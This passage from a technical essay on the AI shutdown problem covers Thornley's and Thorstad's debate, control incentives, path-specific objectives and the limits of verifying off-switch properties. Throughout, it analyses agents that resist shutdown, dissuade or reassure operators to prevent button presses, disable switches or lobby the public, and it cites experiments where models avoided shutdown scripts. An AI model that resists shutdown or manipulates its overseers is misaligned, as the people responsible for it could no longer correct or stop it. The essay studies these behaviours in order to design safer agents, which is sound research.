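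An agent may also resist shutdown because it would take surviving as evidence that it is powerful. It may then expect to make 10 paperclips in runs where it resists and keeps running, and only 3 in runs where it cooperates. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In Thornley's example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a longer run by 0.0001.

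A more theoretical worry is that the agent might not keep these preferences. *Independence*, a standard axiom of decision theory, says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change which of them an agent prefers. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that a broad class of incomplete preferences conflicts with Independence if the agent prefers one lottery to another only when it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Thornley accepts that neutral agents violate Independence. Other people could in principle exploit the violation through a series of trades that leave the agent worse off, and the agent might change its preferences to prevent this. Thornley argues that changing them would be difficult, have drawbacks and probably be easy to notice. An agent can avoid similar trades that exploit incompleteness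 if it makes a plan and sticks to it.

### The 2026 reassessment

Thorstad questions both the theorems and the proposed remedy, but mainly objects to using the shutdown problem to argue that AI threatens human existence. Such arguments depend on agents resisting shutdown even when their actions would lead to catastrophe.

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down, and that a request can change those preferences. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it than not, but prefers to drop it when its owner says "drop it". Similarly, a shutdown request would give the agent evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cared about human wishes would no longer be indifferent between manipulating the button and leaving it alone. Concluding that it would still resist requires assuming that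 it is badly mistaken about those wishes or cares little about them.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds a similar conditional preference into the agent's objective. The agent prefers to shut down if told to and to stay on if told to stay on, and no amount of success at its task can outweigh this. This preference makes the agent obey, but it doesn't by itself determine which instruction the agent would like to receive. In the running example, an agent that puts obedience first can still obey after any choice at D1. If it then makes that choice based on its task, it dissuades the operator.

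The order of events limits Thorstad's objection in the same way. In Thorstad's model, the human makes the request before the agent decides whether to interfere with the button. An agent that talks the human out of making the request therefore has no new evidence to act on. It would have to value the request in advance, as the agent in the off-switch game does.

Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence for resistance limited. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a set of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Ambiguous instructions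 therefore seem to explain much of the resistance. However, these experiments again test how models respond to an announced shutdown, so they don't show whether models would discourage one.

These points weaken the theorems as predictions of what capable agents will do, but they matter less for Thornley's other use of them, as a guide to design. A designer who wants to be sure that an agent won't manipulate its button must still be sure that the agent violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thorstad's considerate agent does so only if its concern for human wishes is reliable.

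Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. In one small grid world, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both available coins. A fully neutral agent does so only half the time, because it has to choose between the two lengths at random. If the longer episode contained a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still choose the short one half the time. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they would be richer without paying tax whether or not they went to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

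The loss is real but narrower than the example might suggest. Under Neutrality+, an agent can still invest. In Thornley's example, it gives up $1 now for $3 later because the gain in long trajectories outweighs the loss in short ones. A neutral robot will also wait for traffic to clear, since a car that destroys it isn't a shutdown signal and so doesn't change the length of its trajectory. The agent does lose the benefit it could have gained by changing when people shut it down, and some loss of this kind is unavoidable for an agent with this property. Whether the property is worth that loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad and Thornley disagree about this.

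| | No control incentive on the button | Shutdown instructability | POST, with Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules out** | influencing the button for the sake of its effect on the agent's utility | disobedience, failure to press when the human ought to, and an agent too costly to shut down | accepting a worse result at every possible length in order to change when shutdown happens |
| **Lets through** | disobedience and side effects on the operator | needless presses, manipulation about other matters, and withheld information if carrying on is still worthwhile on average | side effects, recklessness and some advance commitments to resist |
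| **Needed to check it** | a causal model and the agent's objective | the human's true utility function, and how this human responds to this agent | the agent's choices between runs of different lengths, and evidence that the pattern holds outside training |

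## Why the property cannot be read off source code

To establish that an agent has no control incentive on its button, an analyst needs a causal model of the environment as well as the agent's objective. An analyst can settle some claims about an off switch by inspecting only the program, whose text is the same wherever it runs, but not the claim that the agent doesn't manipulate the switch.

Three claims about off switches are easy to confuse:

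| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| This program halts when its button input reads 1. | the program |
| This policy does not change the chance of a press. | the policy and the environment |
| This objective gives no incentive to control the button. | the objective and the environment, but no particular policy |

Halting when the off switch is pressed is a *code invariant*, a property that holds in every run of a program, whatever its inputs. The claims about policies and objectives are not code invariants, because their truth can change while the program stays the same.

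### One program at three sites

Suppose a program works on some task in steps of at most one second each. It also follows two rules:

1. Once an hour, post the message "all is well".
2. Before every step, read the button input, and halt if it reads 1.

The proof that the program halts on a press is short. Whatever step it is running when the input changes to 1, it finishes that step within a second, reads the button and halts.

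At the first site, the messages go to a log that nobody opens. The operator presses the button when ε is at most 5, as in the running example, so the chance of a press is 0.5 with or without the messages. At the second site, the operator relies on the messages and presses only when ε is 1. At the third site, the operator has learned that an unchanging message can mean a frozen program, and presses when ε is at most 9.

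| Site | Chance of a press if the program posts | Chance if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| nobody reads the messages | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the operator relies on them | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| the operator distrusts them | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The same code leaves the button alone at one site, prevents presses at another and causes them at the third. A test that takes only the code as input must give the same verdict for all three sites, so it will be wrong about at least one of them, however much computing power it has.

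The code determines how the program's inputs lead to its outputs. A press of the off switch is one of those inputs, but the operator, not the code, determines how the program's outputs affect later presses. Shutdown instructability depends on the human in the same way.

The agent's objective doesn't determine whether the property holds either. Suppose an agent can choose at D1 whether to post the messages, posting is free, and the payoffs are those of the running example with s = 2. Staying silent is worth 6 at every site. Posting is worth 6 where nobody reads the messages, 9.2 where the operator relies on them and 2.8 where the operator distrusts them. The objective therefore gives no control incentive at the first site, a reason to post at the second and a reason to stay silent at the third. With s = 10, every option is worth 10 and the incentive disappears at all three sites, but posting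 would still change the chance of a press at the second and third.

Requiring non-manipulation to hold in every possible environment would make it a property of the code, but only programs that behave just like a silent program would meet the requirement. If a program ever produces an output that a silent program wouldn't, some possible operator presses the button in response to exactly that output. The halting invariant, by contrast, holds in every environment and still leaves the program free to do useful work.

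### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

Discussions of AI verification often appeal to undecidability, which is a different obstacle. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns *semantic* properties, which depend only on what a program computes. It doesn't apply to properties of the code's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

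No algorithm can decide from source code whether an arbitrary agent halts when its off switch is pressed. Given any program P, a programmer can write an agent that responds to a press by running P and then halting. This agent halts on a press if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether every such agent halts would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the short one above. A comment on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw a similar conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that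 no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but say that designers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations that they have already proved aligned.

A property is undecidable when every program either has it or lacks it, but no general procedure can always tell which. The question about the status messages has no right answer until somebody specifies the site. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem by defining an alignment property as a set of functions that a program might compute. The status program computes the same function at all three sites, so a property defined this way cannot distinguish the site where the program prevents presses from the site where it has no effect.

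Once an analyst has specified the environment, a program either has the property or does not, but an algorithm may be unable to determine which if the environment allows unlimited time and memory. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate a formal version of corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that idles while it runs some program P and misbehaves only if P finishes.

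If the environment is a finite model, an analyst can always check the pair. Carey and Everitt give every variable in a SCIM, including the exogenous ones, finitely many values, so there are finitely many policies and possible runs. At one site, the analyst can run the model for ten values of ε, with and without the messages, to find the chance of a press under each policy, and can test for a control incentive on the same model.

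Such a check can still take too much computation. An agent with 30 yes-or-no observations has more than a billion possible decision contexts. Gumbau Mezquita notes that checking even one fixed finite structure can be intractable in the worst case. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for solving them.

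Nayebi proposes limiting the check to a finite number of steps, and states that a randomised algorithm can then quickly decide whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero, which seems too strong. Suppose the environment draws a random candidate solution to a logic puzzle, and the agent disables its switch only if the candidate is correct. The chance of a violation is then above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast test would therefore also quickly determine which puzzles have solutions, which most complexity theorists doubt is possible. Simulated runs can show that violations are probably rare, but 1,000 runs would miss a one-in-a-million violation 99.9% of the time.

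### Halting is not the same as shutting down

Even the claim that an agent stops when its switch is pressed can depend on more than its code. Suppose the status program begins by renting three machines and running part of its task on each. When the switch is pressed, it sends each machine a stop request and then halts. The proof that the program halts is still valid, but the work on the rented machines stops only if the requests arrive and the software there carries them out. If each request independently has a 99% chance of working, all three machines stop about 97% of the time.

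This is why Carey and Everitt's model separates D2 from S, which also covers any subagents. The program itself always halts, but it fails their obedience condition because shutdown isn't certain here.

Designers could extend the proof by verifying the code on the rented machines. They would still need assumptions about the network, and if the agent had hired people to do some of the work, that part would have no code to verify. Carey and Everitt add that shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly. A program that halts instantly while refilling a tank satisfies its halting invariant but may leave the valve open.

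### Checking a successor

The same distinction matters when an agent builds its own successor. Soares and colleagues wanted agents to build only successors that also obey shutdown commands. An agent could meet part of this requirement by demanding a proof that the successor's code halts when the off switch is pressed. The proof would remain valid wherever the successor ran and whatever it learned, as long as the code covered by the proof stayed the same.

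To check that the successor won't manipulate its button, the agent has to supply a world model and test the successor's policy or objective against it. The result may stop being true if the successor replaces the model or if the world changes, for instance if the operator at the first site starts to read the log.

Suppose the successor's code maximises a path-specific score and uses a separate model to predict the button's default behaviour. The agent checks this model, finds that the prediction doesn't depend on what the successor does, and approves the successor. The successor later adopts a more accurate model that uses the operator's current facial expression, which brings back the incentive to dissuade the operator, as in the earlier example. The successor's code hasn't changed, because the model is data that the code reads.

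Freezing the model would keep the approval valid only while the model matched the world, and would prevent the successor from learning about a new operator. The agent could instead require a new check whenever the model changes. But if the successor ran that check against its new model, an error in the model could also make the check pass.

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into the next, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such rule, whether a certified safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. He also concludes that adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general system would itself be general and need auditing.

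The conclusion is too pessimistic for halting. A designer can put a fixed outer loop around a replaceable planner. The loop checks the button, runs the planner for at most one second, and repeats. If the planner can't alter the loop, the system halts when the button is pressed, whatever program replaces the planner. Gumbau Mezquita regards restrictions on self-modification as a sacrifice of generality, but this one sacrifices little, since the planner can still change in every other way.

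An outer loop can't guarantee non-manipulation as easily, because the planner's messages have to pass through it to reach the operator. The loop could filter the messages, but to choose which ones to block, it would need a model of how the operator responds to them.

### A small verified shutdown module

The outer loop is an example of the small verified module that Carey recommends for shutdown. Carey sets three requirements for a system with such a module:

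1. The module can override the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

Designers can prove much of the first requirement from the code. The other two concern the system's objective and its environment, so verifying the module doesn't establish them. Carey wants them to hold even if the system's reward function or prior beliefs are wrong, so designers can't rely on a single model of the system and its environment.

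The third requirement matters because a merely indifferent system would remove the module for even a slight gain, as Holtman's simulated agent disabled its button to make 1% more cars. In Carey's example, the gain comes from reusing the module's computing hardware.

Carey also shows why the module shouldn't depend on the system's model of its actions. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard in which an agent follows a person's suggestions for a trial period and then checks how well its model predicted them. If the predictions were poor, the agent defers to the person from then on. But suppose the agent's model treats two different actions as one, and the person always chooses the better of the two. The model's predictions appear perfect, so the agent stops deferring and always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the agent can ignore the person's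 instructions permanently.

A module that only checks whether its input is 1 avoids this kind of error because it doesn't rely on a model to distinguish a person's press from a rock falling on the button. It responds to both in the same way, so it may stop the system needlessly.

Verified code also depends on hardware. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs. Dickson points out that the check didn't cover a defective transistor or the physical process of landing. He cites an analysis in which programming and software failures account for only about 20% of the total risk of a Mars mission failing. Likewise, a proof about a shutdown module covers only what happens after the signal enters the module, so it doesn't show that the wire from the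 button is intact.

### Successors that inherit their values

Nayebi proposes to control successors by copying a fixed set of values into each one. The agent's utility has five components, which reward it for waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. They are weighted so that the four safety components outweigh the task. In the multi-step version, the agent can create subagents, and it counts as corrigible only if all of them are corrigible. The theorem assumes that every new subagent inherits the five components.

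Comparing the code of parent and successor can show whether the successor has inherited the formulas, but not whether the formulas will produce the same behaviour. The component for switch access compares the agent's prediction of whether the switch would work after its action with its prediction of whether the switch would work if it did nothing. A successor that wrongly believed the switch didn't use a certain network connection would predict that closing the connection would not affect the switch, so it would incur no penalty for closing it, even though this would disable the switch.

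That component also measures whether pressing the switch would work, not whether the operator will want to press it, so a reassuring message leaves it unchanged. The truthfulness component penalises the message if it is false. "All is well" may be true at one site and false at another, so the truthfulness of even a fixed message depends on where the program runs.

The theorem about many steps applies only to very short-sighted agents. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, the weight it gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and let α₄ be the weight on avoiding side effects. One of the theorem's safety margins, $\Delta_3$, must satisfy

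$$\Delta_3 > \frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

By Nayebi's definitions, $\Delta_3$ is less than α₄ and $B_{\max}$, which is roughly the sum of the weights, is more than 4α₄. The inequality can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with γ = 0.1 weights a reward five steps away at one hundred-thousandth of an immediate one. Few agents that plan long projects or build successors would meet this condition, so the theorem gives little assurance about them.

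Nayebi also considers attackers who overwrite the inherited values. Since no algorithm can check every possible altered agent, the paper describes three remaining options: restrict which agents people may run, accept statistical guarantees, or combine incentives with detection and response.

### Proofs relative to a world model

Designers can also include the environment in what they verify. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Without a world model, they explain, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not the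 effects of those outputs.

For the status program, the specification might be that posting messages changes the chance of a press by at most one percentage point. A verifier would accept the program if given a model of the first site and reject it if given a model of either of the other two sites. The specification could also concern incentives. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the external world, which might be sufficient for safety without being necessary.

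Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification covers every possible world. The halting invariant fits level 5. Non-manipulation would be useless at that level, since only a program that behaves like the silent one would pass. They allow a single system to combine levels, so designers could verify the shutdown module in all possible worlds and use an audited causal model for the operator.

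It may be impossible to model people both accurately and in a form that others can understand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If an operator's set includes relying on the status messages, the program fails. If the designer excludes that behaviour, the program passes, but the proof then depends on the exclusion being correct.

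A guarantee also weakens over time if the model may be wrong. If the chance of a model error is at most δ per step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should do so in reality with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% per hour, this lower bound is about 98% after a day and 49% after 30 days.

Dickson doubts that the approach can deliver strong guarantees about the most serious AI risks, because mathematical proofs concern systems of symbols and the relevant parts of the world are too complex to model precisely. In one of his examples, which resembles the status message, a developer who wants to prove that a chatbot's reply won't spread misinformation can't know whether the recipient will post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and so can't tell whose minds to model. An off switch is easier because designers may know who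 the operators are, but they still need to know how those operators will respond.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises two further objections in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. First, even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Second, even with a proof relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather examine specific threats directly.

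The objection about parameters doesn't apply to a small module kept separate from the neural network, and Dalrymple and colleagues include remotely operated kill switches among their suggested near-term applications. The objection applies more strongly to a proof that the network's policy won't influence the operator, because that proof would have to cover both the network's outputs and the operator's responses.

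Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general worry about modelling by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This seems right but incomplete. Someone who declares the status program harmless after reading its code has assumed that nobody relies on its messages. A written model would at least allow the operator to correct that mistake.

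## What the causal model must get right

A proof that an agent has no incentive to control its off switch depends on the causal model being accurate. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the causal relationships to be known, but add that many of these follow from design choices about the agent and its objective. For an off switch, those choices determine the wiring and the payoffs, but not how the operator behaves.

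A model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its intended use (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). A model that accurately predicts how fast an agent will finish its task may therefore leave out the operator, but then it can't support any claim about the off switch.

### A missing arrow

Suppose an analyst audits the running example by listing everything the agent can physically do to the button. The button is in a locked room, and the agent has no access to its wiring. The analyst therefore draws no arrow from D1 to B and fixes the probability of a press at 0.5.

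| D1 | Expected utility in the analyst's model | Expected utility in the world |
|---|---|---|
| leave | 6 | 6 |
| dissuade | 5 | 8.2 |
| provoke | 5.5 | 2.3 |

In the analyst's diagram, no path runs from D1 through the button to the utility, so the soundness theorem rules out a control incentive. The analyst has applied the theorem correctly, but the diagram omits the agent's ability to influence the operator by talking to them. In reality, the agent gets 8.2 by dissuading the operator from pressing the button, compared with 6 for leaving them alone.

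Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow allows for an influence that may turn out to be zero, while a missing arrow rules the influence out. If the diagram lacks an arrow it should have, the analyst can wrongly certify that the agent has no control incentive on the off switch. It is therefore safer to draw an arrow when in doubt, although an unnecessary arrow can prevent the analyst from certifying a design that has no such incentive. An analyst who draws every possible arrow can't certify anything, so someone has to justify each omission.

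In Holtman's car factory, the agent can press or disable the button, but the main danger is that it can also lobby the public, which an audit of physical access would miss. If the agent does nothing, people press the button after six steps. When the agent received no compensation for a press and could gain at least 1.5 steps with each act of lobbying, it delayed the press beyond the end of a 25-step run. Holtman's general model treats a machine that the agent controls with digital commands as no different in kind from a person it influences with messages over the internet. An analyst looking for missing arrows would do well to do the same.

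### What counts as the button

A causal model can use the wrong variables even if all its arrows are correct. Suppose operators with ε = 1 or 2 press the button, while those with ε from 3 to 5 pull the plug. Stopping is worth 2 to the agent either way. After being dissuaded, only operators with ε = 1 still act.

If the designer marks only the button as delicate, the path-specific score holds the button to its default behaviour but lets persuasion affect the plug. Leaving the operator alone scores 6, and dissuading them scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.4, so the agent dissuades them. If the designer also marks the plug as delicate, the score for dissuading falls back to 5. The relevant variable therefore has to cover anything people might do to stop the agent.

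The operator's state of mind needs its own variable too. A model with a variable only for whether somebody pressed the button can't distinguish an operator who sees no reason to press it from one who can't hear the alarm. Also, the exogenous variables in a SCIM are independent, so the model must include any common cause of two of its variables. In the running example, ε affects only the button, but if worried operators also gave the agent less help with its task, their worry would affect both B and U. An analyst who left it out would wrongly attribute the utility lost through lack of help to the button.

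*Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* lists among the limits of its method that it is unclear how to divide a real setting into variables and that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe.

### Default behaviour learned from influenced operators

A path-specific score also needs an estimate of how the button behaves by default. Taking it from the agent's own logs, the obvious source, gives the wrong value if the agent has already influenced its operators. Suppose the agent spent the past year dissuading operators from pressing the button. The logs show a press 10% of the time, although operators left alone would press half the time. If the estimate of 0.1 is imposed, the agent doesn't save its work, because saving is worthwhile only when the imposed chance is above 0.25.

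A fixed error of this kind only makes the agent plan badly, but the incentive to dissuade operators returns if the designer keeps updating the estimate. Suppose the agent maximises its total score over two days, and the designer sets the second day's imposed chance of a press from the first day's logs. Dissuading operators on the first day scores 5 instead of 6, but it lowers that chance from 0.5 to 0.1. The second day's score then rises from 6 to 9.2, which makes the total 14.2 instead of 12.

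Clean data would have to come from operators the agent had not influenced, who may differ from its present operators. For recommender systems, Carey points to work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour. Under some assumptions, this lets them estimate what users would have clicked on if the recommender had not changed their preferences.

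### Why data alone do not settle the graph

More data might not reveal a missing arrow. Everitt and colleagues describe two diagrams that fit the same observations but imply different incentives, and Carey supplies the functions. The agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, and a variable W always copies D. The utility is W + D in one diagram and 2D in the other, which has no arrow from W to the utility.

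To apply this to an off switch, let D = 1 mean that the agent reassures the operator and W = 1 that the button stays unpressed:

| Utility | Agent reassures | Agent stays silent | Agent reassures, but a tester presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| W + D | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2D | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agent does best to reassure the operator in both cases. If the button had responded as though the agent had stayed silent, the utility would have been 1 in the first case and still 2 in the second, so the agent has a control incentive on the button only in the first. The agent's logs would be identical in both cases, whatever policy it followed, because the button always matches its choice, but the tester can tell the cases apart by intervening.

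Real operators are less predictable, so real logs would include some cases where the operator pressed the switch after being reassured. But those operators might also have been the most worried or the least helpful, so the logs alone wouldn't be enough to tell how much of the lost utility the press caused.

Everitt and colleagues also describe two diagrams that differ only in the direction of an arrow between two variables that always match. Suppose a warning light is on exactly when the operator is worried, and the agent responds to the light. If worried operators switch on the light, changing their worry changes what the agent does, but if the light causes the worry, changing the worry has no effect on the agent. Again, finding out which is true requires an intervention.

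Some of these experiments are easy for an off switch. Testers can press the button at random moments and see what the agent does. Testing the arrow from D1 to B is harder, because testers would have to vary what the agent says to real operators, and some of those messages would be attempts at manipulation.

### Effects that experiments cannot measure

Some path-specific effects cannot be identified even by a researcher who can perform every possible intervention. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) explains when this happens, using the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly.

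Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The answer depends on what each patient's pneumonia would be with AZT, because pneumonia affects survival directly, and on what it would be without AZT, because pneumonia determines the antibiotics. A trial either gives a patient the drug or doesn't, so it can't measure both values for the same patient. The same question about painkillers can be answered because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so only one value is needed for each patient's headaches.

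In general, if the exogenous variables are independent, experiments can't determine the effect of X on Y along the chosen paths exactly when some variable W has all three of these:

- a path from X to W that the analyst includes;
- a path from W to Y that the analyst includes;
- a path from W to Y that the analyst excludes.

(*Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* restates this condition with an extra "no", which reverses it, but its own example fits the original.)

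The running example doesn't contain this pattern, because the only excluded arrow starts at D1. Two experiments are enough to find the score for dissuading. In the first, operators are left alone and press the button half the time. The second holds the button pressed or unpressed while the agent dissuades the operator, which yields scores of 1 and 9 respectively. The score for dissuading is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.

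The pattern appears once the agent's work affects both its utility and the operator's decision. Suppose the agent can work carefully, which is the default, or fast. Half of all jobs go well with either method, and the operator presses the button when the work is bad. Carrying on yields 10 if the work is good and 4 if it is bad, stopping after a press yields 2, and working fast adds 1. The path-specific score for working fast combines the quality of the fast work with the press that careful work would have led to:

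| Which jobs go well? | Careful work | Button under the default | Fast work | Score for working fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same jobs with both methods | good | unpressed | good | 11 |
| | bad | pressed | bad | 3 |
| opposite jobs | good | unpressed | bad | 5 |
| | bad | pressed | good | 3 |

The average score for working fast is 7 if both methods succeed on the same jobs and 4 if they succeed on opposite jobs. Working carefully scores 6 either way, so the agent should work fast in the first case and carefully in the second. Yet every experiment gives the same results in both cases, because each job can be done only once.

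A simulator avoids this obstacle by running the same job twice with the same random numbers, once with each method. But the result then depends on what the programmer assumed about which jobs fail, and the experiments can't confirm that assumption. *Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives* mentions independence between counterfactuals as another assumption that would determine the score. In this example, if success with one method is independent of success with the other, working fast scores 5.5 and the agent works carefully. Without such an assumption, the designer knows only that the score is between 4 and 7.

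This uncertainty affects how well the agent plans, but it doesn't restore the incentive as long as the imposed press doesn't depend on what the agent does. It is a bigger problem for measuring an incentive. Carey points out that the definitions of response, control and impact incentives all compare what would happen in different hypothetical worlds. Calculating the strength of an incentive requires quantifying these comparisons, though applying the graphical criteria doesn't.

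### Whose model counts

A claim about an agent's incentives might refer to the designer's model, the model used to compute the training objective, or the agent's own model. If the arrow from conversation to the button is missing, the consequences depend on which model it is missing from.

Omitting the arrow from the designer's model can produce a false certificate, as it did for the analyst who checked only physical access. Omitting it from the model that computes the training objective can be harmless or even useful. If an agent trains in a simulator whose operators can't be persuaded, it only loses utility by trying to dissuade them, so training favours leaving them alone. If the arrow is missing from the agent's own model, the agent expects no benefit from trying to dissuade anyone until it learns that persuasion works.

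The opposite mistake can also cause trouble. Suppose operators ignore everything the agent tells them, but the agent believes it can dissuade them. The designer's diagram correctly has no arrow from D1 to B, so the agent has no control incentive on the button. The agent still tries to dissuade the operators, expecting 8.2 and getting 5.

In Carey's definitions, a control incentive depends on the real environment, while *intent* depends on a model of the agent's beliefs. Under one version of the intent definition, an agent that dissuades the operator intends to influence the button if, without that influence, dissuading would be no better than leaving the operator alone. The mistaken agent meets this condition because it believes that dissuading would then be worth 5 and leaving the operator alone is worth 6. A designer must use the agent's model to predict what the agent will attempt, and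 an accurate model to predict whether the attempt will work.

### Planning with a deliberately false model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, uses two models of the agent's world. The *learning world* describes how the agent builds up a model of its real surroundings, and the *planning world* is designed to differ from reality. The agent finds the action with the highest expected utility in the planning world and performs it in the real one. Holtman uses this approach to design an emergency stop button and an input terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function without giving the agent an incentive to manipulate them.

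The planning world is a specification for the agent, not a theory about its surroundings. Holtman explains the difference with a game in which a player throws two dice and adds the numbers. Suppose someone throws two ones and records a score of 12. This refutes the model if it is a theory of how people play the game, but if the model specifies the rules, the player has made a mistake.

In the running example, the agent could learn from experience that dissuasion reduces the chance that the operator presses the switch to 0.1. Its planning world would omit that effect and keep the chance at 0.5, so the agent would leave the operator alone, as it does under a path-specific score. Better knowledge of the operator wouldn't bring the incentive back, because the designer removes the arrow after the agent has learned the effect.

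The designer still has to find the right arrow to remove. If the learned model represents a press only as "the session ends", removing the arrows into a variable labelled "button" does nothing. The rest of the planning world must also be accurate enough to plan with. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman warns that an agent with an imperfect model has an incentive to exploit the model's errors unless it discounts uncertain predictions. For example, if 100 plans are each worth 6 and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 8.5 on average.

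Whether a designer can edit the planning world depends on how the agent is built. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, compares keeping the world model separate from the agent with combining the two in one system. A separate model at least gives the designer something to copy and alter. The paper also notes that there is still no general-purpose world model for the language environments these agents work in.

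### Taking the model from the agent

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well after a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The approximation becomes exact as the agent becomes optimal. Designers might therefore be able to extract a causal model from a capable agent instead of building one.

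The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose option B is better than option A by 3 after one intervention, and A is better than B by an unknown amount x after another. A researcher tells the agent that the second intervention will happen with probability p and the first with probability 1 − p. An optimal agent switches from B to A when px = 3(1 − p). If it switches at p = 0.75, then x is 1. The researcher can work out the graph and its probabilities by repeating this with many mixtures of interventions.

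The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment. This excludes the off-switch problem, where D1 affects U through B. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. The theorem also requires the agent to adapt to every local intervention on the environment's variables. If the agent is not optimal, the recovered model may miss weak causal links.

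A later theorem does cover agents that change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as n steps in sequence. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an estimate P̂ recovered from the agent's policy satisfies

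$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues, since a competent agent tends to choose the one it is more likely to achieve. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also prove that the method can't work for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because an optimal policy for such an agent needn't contain any information about these probabilities.

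A competent agent may not have learned that operators occasionally press the off switch, because the bound on its error can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 7 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%. It is about 1.5 points for an event with a probability of 1%, which is more than the probability itself.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment and can reach any state from any other. Both assumptions can fail with an off switch, because the operator's state of mind is hidden and an agent that has been shut down permanently can't return to work. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the first limit.

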